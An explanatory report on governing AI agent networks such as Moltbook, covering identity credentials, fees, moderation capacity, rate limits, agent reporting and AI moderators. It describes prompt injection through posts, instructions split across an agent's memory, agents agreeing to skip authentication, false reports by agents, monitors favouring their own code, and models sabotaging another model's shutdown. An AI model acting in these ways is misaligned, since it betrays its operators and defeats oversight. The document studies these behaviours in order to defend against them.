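| Deposit or fee | Someone paid | Who paid, and for how many agents | Excludes some hobbyists and poorer users | X has tested a fee on new human users |

An agent identifier is usually a name tied to a cryptographic key. The agent signs a random message to show that it holds the secret part of the key, so others can recognise it next time. *AgentDID* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that lets agents create and manage their own identifiers and checks whether an agent's abilities are still valid.

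Identifiers that are free to create do not prevent Sybil attacks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many identities and uses them to endorse itself. Another agent looking for a reliable seller would find many apparently satisfied customers, and the reputation system would not show that they all came from one source.

Agents also lack a common identifier. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes three standards for the Ethereum blockchain alone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that companies increasingly issue their own identifiers, each in a different format.

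With **signed delegation**, the operator signs a statement of what the agent may do. For example, a traveller might authorise the holder of a certain key to spend up to $200 on train tickets before the end of the month. The agent presents this statement with its own signature, and the ticket seller checks both signatures, the amount and the date. *AI Identity* (2026) surveys credentials that bind an agent to its owner in such ways, and also covers OAuth 2.1, a set of rules for giving a program limited access to an account without handing over the password.

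An agent with valid authorisation may still act against its operator's intentions. An attacker can plant instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent may then use its genuine permissions for the attacker. It would still pass every identity check. *When Agents Talk* identified 3,378 explicitly malicious posts in a sample of 228,684 from Moltbook. These included attempts to steal credentials and to get agents to install untrusted software.

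Agents can also undermine the check. *Toward Web 4.0* describes an experiment in which language model agents sometimes agreed to skip authentication. Conventional software should therefore enforce the check instead of leaving the decision to the model.

Verifiable Credentials is the World Wide Web Consortium's general standard for signed digital claims. The US standards body NIST has started work on identity and authorization specifically for AI agents, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*.

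An issuer gives someone a **personhood credential** after checking that they are a real person who does not already have one. World ID, for example, uses iris scans. A well-designed credential produces a different pseudonym for each website, so a site can recognize a returning user without learning their name, and two sites cannot link their records of the same person.

A forum could use such credentials to limit each person to five agents. If fifty agents agreed, at least ten people would then be behind them, unless someone had bought or borrowed credentials. A person could still run five dishonest agents. The limit would also be too low for a business with hundreds of legitimate agents, which might instead have to label them all as its own.

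*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends allowing each person one root credential and binding every agent to a person, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. But it warns that the usual checks, such as identity documents, phone numbers and credit cards, are hard to scale. Public links to owners would also endanger people who need anonymity, such as dissidents. A platform could reduce this risk by showing that two agents share an owner without revealing who the owner is.

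**Deposits and fees.** Payment answers Douceur's objection to puzzles, because an operator can reuse one computer for many accounts but must pay for each account separately. In 2023, X began charging some new users in New Zealand and the Philippines one dollar a year to post. At that price, Nagli's million registrations would have cost a million dollars, but fifty agents faking public agreement would cost only fifty dollars. A fee therefore deters bulk spam much better than it deters a valuable fraud that needs few accounts.

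A refundable deposit is easier on honest operators. At 5 percent interest, a $20 deposit costs an honest operator about $1 a year, while an operator caught cheating loses the full $20. The deterrent still depends on the chance of being caught, so a deposit cannot replace detection.

### Wikipedia's licences for bots

Wikipedia has required approval for bots for about two decades. On the English edition, an operator normally has to open a separate account for the bot and apply to run it for a specific task. A group of experienced volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, reviews the request in public, where other editors can comment. The group usually asks for a short trial and inspects the resulting edits. It approves only tasks that are useful, harmless and wanted by other editors. An approved bot's account carries a flag, so editors can filter out its routine changes. Administrators can block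 a bot that malfunctions, and the operator is responsible for what it does.

Researchers have disagreed about how much Wikipedia's bots conflict. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) found that bots on the English edition had each undone other bots' edits an average of 105 times over ten years, compared with three times for people. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) then examined what the bots had been doing and found that most of the supposed fights were routine maintenance, such as one bot updating links that another had created.

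Declared bots can also do valuable work. In *When the Levee Breaks* (2013), Geiger and Halfaker studied periods in 2011 when ClueBot NG, a bot that removes vandalism, was down. Bad edits took almost twice as long to be removed during those periods. Neither result isolates the effect of the approval system, because there is no similar Wikipedia without one. But they show that a site can admit large amounts of automation and still hold named operators responsible for it.

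Requiring approval also makes undeclared bots easier to deal with, because administrators only have to prove that someone is running a bot without permission, not that the operator meant harm. On an agent network, the equivalent offence would be running an unregistered agent or registering one under a false owner.

The review itself would be harder to copy. A Wikipedia bot usually has a narrow task, and editors can undo its mistakes. A general-purpose agent may do something new every day, so a trial of fifty actions is weak evidence of how it will behave later. Agents also far outnumber Wikipedia bots. If each review took half an hour, reviewing the 207,000 agents that Moltbook listed as verified in June would take one person nearly 60 years of full-time work. A platform could reserve such reviews for agents that want special powers, such as posting in bulk or handling other people's money.

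### What model providers can see and stop

Unlike a platform, a model provider can read the instructions behind an agent's posts. It also has the customer's login and payment details, and it can see one customer's activity across several platforms.

OpenAI used this position in October 2026 to ban accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, which The Record described in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by locals who did not know whom they worked for. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. The social media comments they wrote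 with ChatGPT seem to have attracted little attention.

An editor who received one of the articles would have seen only the text and a plausible name, but a provider can see one customer writing as seven different journalists or asking for a document that looks leaked. This evidence of deception does not depend on how natural the text sounds, so it is valuable now that AI-text detectors are unreliable.

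However, a provider's ban does not retract the published articles or close the research centre, and the operators can open new accounts or move to another provider. Providers and platforms therefore need to share leads, as Meta did when it told OpenAI about a Russian network.

Outsiders also have to trust the provider's judgement, since the evidence consists of private conversations. Checking customers' instructions for signs of a campaign means processing instructions from novelists, journalists and patients too. A novelist might well ask for a fake leaked document as part of a plot. A mistaken ban could also shut down all of a customer's agents on every site where they work.

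None of this helps when an operator runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), because no provider is involved. The developer cannot withdraw copies that people already have. If the operator rents computers to run the model, the hosting company has payment records but may not know what the computers are doing. An operator who owns the hardware leaves no such records.

An operator doesn't need the most capable model to run malicious agents that escape detection. In the tests of Bot-Mod, malicious agents ran on models small enough for a good home computer, and a moderator reading only their posts missed about half of the agents. For agents like these, an overseer has to rely on checks that work whatever model the agent uses, such as deposits and personhood credentials.

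## How can rules be enforced when agents are fast and easily copied?

A platform that knows who runs its agents still has to detect when they break the rules and respond. On human platforms, software settles most cases and people review the few that remain. Agents can write far faster than people can read, and an operator can replace a banned agent within minutes.

### How much could people review?

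Moltbook received about 3.86 million comments in its first two weeks. If a reviewer spent 15 seconds reading and judging each comment, with no time to read the surrounding discussion, reviewing them all would take about 16,100 hours. Finishing within those two weeks would require about 200 reviewers working 40 hours a week. The busiest day, with up to 2.2 million comments, would have required more than 1,100 people working eight-hour shifts.

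A random sample of 1,000 comments would take one person about four hours. It gives a good estimate of how common a problem is, but it can easily miss a small campaign:

| Share of comments that break a rule | Number among 3.86 million | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 193,000 | 50 | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 38,600 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
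| 0.1% | 3,860 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 386 | 0.1 | 10% |

The four accounts that flooded the site on 5 February wrote at least 3.4 percent of all comments, so about 34 of the 1,000 sampled comments would have been theirs. The sample would probably have missed a fraud that used only 386 comments. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of those, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 comments.

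Reviewers can save time by starting with the accounts that post the most harmful content. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a program to label about 2.5 million posts and comments from Moltbook. Ten of the 30,528 accounts wrote 20.5 percent of the content it labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. A person could read 100 items by each of the ten in about four hours and correct the program's mistakes. Removing those accounts would help only if their operators could not quickly replace them.

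### What does a ban achieve?

A person banned from a social network has to start again without their history and contacts there. An agent loses less because its instructions and memory are usually stored outside the platform. OpenClaw, for example, keeps its memory in text files, so an operator can open a new account and continue with the same agent.

Suppose a fraudulent agent works for ten hours before each ban. If restarting it takes a minute, the agent loses less than 0.2 percent of its time to bans. If new accounts have to wait 24 hours before they can contact strangers, it loses 24 of every 34 hours, or about 71 percent. But an operator can prepare spare accounts in advance, as the supplier of 575,000 dormant accounts in Pakistan did. A waiting period therefore has to be combined with a limit on how many accounts each operator can hold.

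A ban also cannot undo what an agent has already passed on. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* (2026) quotes a warning from the security firm Palo Alto Networks that an attacker can split a harmful instruction into harmless-looking pieces, which an agent with lasting memory saves and later puts together. Deleting the attacker's posts would leave the saved pieces in place.

Sanctions can also apply to the operator, the model or the tools the agent uses:

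| Target | What the operator loses | How the operator can get round it | Who else may suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Its reputation and contacts | Restart the agent under a new name | Few people |
| Operator | All their agents on the platform | Borrow or buy another identity | Users of the operator's honest agents |
| Model | Access to a provider's models | Change provider or run an open-weight model | Every honest agent on the model, if a platform blocks it entirely |
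| Tools | One ability, such as sending payments | Find another supplier | Users who need the tool for honest work |

Sanctions on operators hurt more than sanctions on accounts, but they depend on the identity checks described in the previous section. Blocking a whole model rarely makes sense, since it punishes thousands of operators for the conduct of one. A provider can instead cut off a single customer.

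Withdrawing an agent's access to a tool is often the most practical way to enforce a rule. A fraudster who cannot receive money gains nothing from a hundred new accounts, and a payment company can freeze the money without knowing which agent asked for it. A platform can also stop an agent from messaging strangers while letting it finish other work for its user. These judgements are based on how agents work, not on experiments.

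### Do limits set beforehand work?

Some controls, such as rate limits, take effect before anyone has judged an agent's behaviour. A reach limit caps how many others an agent can contact. Quarantine holds back a post until it passes a check. An automatic halt stops activity when a measure such as the number of payments per minute crosses a threshold.

The evidence on halts comes from financial markets, where programs also act faster than supervisors. During the US "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic mechanism stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and its price then began to recover. But a Chinese rule of January 2016 closed the stock market for the day after a 7 percent fall. This happened twice in four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before the market closed. Agents that know what triggers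 a halt might also rush to act before it, and an attacker could trigger one deliberately to stop everyone else.

Evidence on reach limits comes from WhatsApp, a network of human users. In April 2020, it began allowing messages that had already been forwarded many times to be forwarded to only one chat at a time. The company reported that the number of such messages fell by 70 percent. That shows less spreading, though not necessarily less harm.

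Moltbook provides evidence about agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of its instructions to compare behaviour before and after each change:

| Change in 2026 | Reported result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January: at most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect | Some accounts far exceeded the limit |
| 8 February: at most 3 posts, 20 comments and one new community in an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell 88% | The week before included the comment flood |
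| 14 February: no cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts fell 83% | Other posts there fell by about 79% |
| 25 February: a maths puzzle before a post becomes visible | The share of posts marked as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% | The site relaxed its rules on following at the same time |
| About 1 March: agents should not post merely because time has passed | Posts fell 48% | Only four days of data followed |

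The figures reported by Zerhoudi and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. The limit of 100 comments was evidently not enforced, since five days later one account was commenting about every two seconds. An instruction restrains only agents that follow it, so to stop a flood, the platform's server has to reject every comment over the limit.

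The limits on new agents may not account for the full 88 percent decline in their first-day activity. First-day posts fell only from 3.78 to 3.57 per agent, still above the supposed maximum of three. Nearly all of the decline was in comments, which fell from about 29 per new agent to 0.4. A cap of 20 comments could have caused that only if a few new agents had previously written almost all of them. Comparing new agents with older ones, which the cap did not cover, would show how much of the decline the cap caused.

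The same problem affects the cryptocurrency rule. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent in the first week, because other posts declined almost as fast. The share had fallen to 15.1 percent by the week before the 25 February changes, then rose to 53.1 percent in the week after them.

The puzzle, by contrast, may have worked better than the spam figures suggest. Agents submitted about 31,600 posts a day after the change, up from 12,200, but the share that passed verification fell from 60.3 to 27.6 percent. Verified posts therefore rose only from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, so quarantine held back most of the surge. However, a maths puzzle tests an agent's ability, not its honesty, so the posts that passed were not necessarily better.

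### What happens when agents report one another?

A platform could ask its agents to help find violations. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in simulations where agents marketed products, competed as chatbots or shared a fishery. Half of the agents were prone to break the rules. Some were told to win at all costs, and others ran on a model trained on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations.

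In the simplest system, any report permanently removed the accused agent. Rule-breaking agents exploited this by filing false reports against competitors. When the rule-breakers ran on the badly trained model, the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot simulations. The system worked better in the fishery, where even bad agents gained from reporting others that took too many fish.

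Checking each report with a small language model improved results in all 12 combinations of simulation and bad agent. Removing agents that filed false reports worked very well against agents told to abuse the system, but in one case it did worse than removing agents at random, because good agents also make mistakes.

The most dependable system gave each agent a reputation as a reporter:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

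Here v is the number of reports that the checker confirmed, f is the number it rejected, and k sets how severe the penalty is. Each false report costs more than the one before. With k at 3, the reputations compare as follows with a system that gives true and false reports equal weight:

| Confirmed reports | False reports | Equal weight | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
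| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

The system checks an accused agent once its reporters' reputations add up to at least 0.67. One newcomer's report is enough, but an agent with three false reports and no true ones needs other reporters to back it up. If true and false reports count equally, an agent can keep a decent reputation by mixing the two. Escalating penalties prevent this. They gave the best or second-best result in 11 of the 12 combinations, and in eight of the 12 they required less checking than reviewing every report.

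Removed agents could not come back in these simulations. On a real network, an operator whose agent's reputation had fallen to 0.10 could restart it at 0.67. To prevent this, the platform would have to give newcomers less weight or attach the reputation to the operator.

### Moltbook's moderation and the agents' own corrections

Schlicht let his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, run much of Moltbook. "I have no idea what he's doing," Schlicht told NBC News, according to Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts* (2026). By early March, the site had marked as spam 10.0 percent of the posts and 1.1 percent of the comments in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data.

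Votes contributed almost nothing to moderation. Agents cast only 1,084 downvotes across 6.7 million comments. The ten authors with the most harmful content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

Agents did sometimes object in words. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found that 18.4 percent of 39,026 posts contained language urging action, and that these posts drew a larger share of warnings than others did. It relied on keywords, so a post could count merely because it contained "use" or "should". *MoltNet* found at least one complaint about automated token-minting posts in 21 of the 30 communities that had received and discussed such posts.

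The agents being criticized rarely addressed these objections. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit. After someone challenged a comment, its author returned to the exchange in 1.2 percent of cases on Moltbook and 40.9 percent on Reddit. The gap is somewhat uncertain because the keyword search for challenges was much less precise on Moltbook. But when a language model classified the exchanges, it found only four of 1,005 on Moltbook in which the author returned and properly addressed the criticism, compared with about a third on Reddit.

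In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied what a model saw before it wrote its next comment. GPT-5.4 used words of correction or clarification in 40.9 percent of cases when it could read the challenge, 7.8 percent when it could not, and 7.3 percent when it saw a comment on the same topic that challenged nothing. A forum could therefore get more corrections by showing criticism to the agent concerned. Moltbook tried something similar around 1 March, when it told agents to respond first to activity on their own posts, but the share of threads in which the post's author took part did not rise over the next four days.

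### Can AI moderators do the work?

Language models can read every comment for much less than human reviewers would cost. If each of the 3.86 million comments takes 500 tokens to process, including the rules, and a model costs $1 per million tokens, the total is about $1,900. Human reviewers paid $20 an hour would cost about $320,000.

Mistakes add to the work. If the model wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless comments and nearly all comments are harmless, people have to check about 38,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, that would take 16 full-time reviewers the whole two weeks. Bot-Mod, the system that questions agents, had a false positive rate much higher than 1 percent. It also needs up to 16 runs of the moderating model per case, one for the first estimate and five for each of three answers.

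Accuracy is hard to establish when one model grades another. Ye and Steinhardt used GPT-5-mini to decide which agents had broken the rules, and checked it against a more expensive judge based on GPT-5.4. The two agreed on 81 to 89 percent of agents, and GPT-5-mini tended to miss violations. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may share errors that the comparison would not reveal.

Models are particularly poor at judging their own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write computer code and then rate it. When the code appeared in a new conversation, as if from a user, the ratings separated working code from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99. When a model wrote and rated the code in the same response, AUROC fell to 0.89, mainly because the model rated faulty code too highly. In another test, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure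 code that followed an attacker's planted instructions.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias depended on where the code appeared in the conversation, and it was much weaker or absent when another model had written the code. A developer who tests a monitor on other models' work could therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own work. Starting a new conversation for each review avoids much of the problem.

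Using a different model as moderator helps less if it resembles the model it moderates. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Similar moderators also miss the same things. If two moderators each miss 10 percent of harmful posts and their errors are independent, only 1 percent of harmful posts will get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent will.

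Models may also protect an agent they have worked with. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) gave models tasks that could lead to another model's shutdown. Every model tested sometimes interfered, for example by introducing errors or disabling the shutdown process. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, confirmed that this happened more often when the two models had worked well together. But models did much the same for a human employee who faced dismissal, so loyalty to other AIs probably doesn't explain it. A platform can reduce the risk by not telling its moderator whom it is judging or what will happen to them.

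### What should happen when a platform stops the wrong agent?

Stopping an agent by mistake may leave its user with a paid flight and no hotel, or with only half a company's records moved to a new database. Strict screening before entry can also do harm. Kyle Kingsbury, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted in 2025, described struggling to screen out applications written by language models. He wrote that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community".

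The more an action would harm an honest user, the surer a platform should be before taking it. Suppose a fraud would cost its victim $500, a short pause would cost an honest user $5, and a permanent ban would cost that user $500. If p is the probability that the agent is fraudulent, the platform should act when p × (harm prevented) exceeds (1 − p) × (cost to an honest user). A pause is worthwhile when p is above about 1 percent, and a ban is worthwhile only when p is above 50 percent. Bot-Mod's estimated precision of 28 percent would justify a pause but not a ban.

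The agent needs a notice that software can read, so that it stops trying and can save its work. The operator needs a plain-language notice that names the action, the rule, the suspended permissions and the appeal deadline. This notice should go directly to the operator, since a hijacked agent might not pass it on. The platform should also let the agent finish or cancel tasks that would be dangerous to leave half done.

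Agents can write appeals as fast as they write posts, so a platform has to limit how many each operator can file. A refundable deposit might deter frivolous appeals, but the first appeal should be free. Software can restore an agent when the platform has obviously made a mistake. A person should decide whether a ban becomes permanent, which is feasible if pauses resolve most cases.

### Light rules or strict ones?

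One argument for light rules is that most agents do little harm. Restrictions mainly burden honest operators, who obey them, while fraudsters look for ways around them. Fees and waiting periods hurt small operators most. Strict rules can also stop useful behaviour that only looks alarming. For example, researchers mistook routine maintenance by Wikipedia's bots for fights.

Those who favour strict rules argue that agents act quickly and can harm people who never joined the network. J. Nathan Matias (2026), a researcher who studies online communities, wrote in November that he expected both deliberate and unintended harassment by agents to become more common. He linked to a blog post by someone who said an AI agent had written a "hit piece" about them. One case doesn't show how common the problem is, but a later ban would not have repaired the damage.

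Whether an agent needs permission in advance should depend on whether its action can be reversed. A forum can delete a silly or repetitive post, so it can let agents post freely within a rate limit that its server enforces. Nobody can reliably take back a leaked password or a payment to a fraudster, so actions like these should require permission first, even if that slows down the honest majority of agents.
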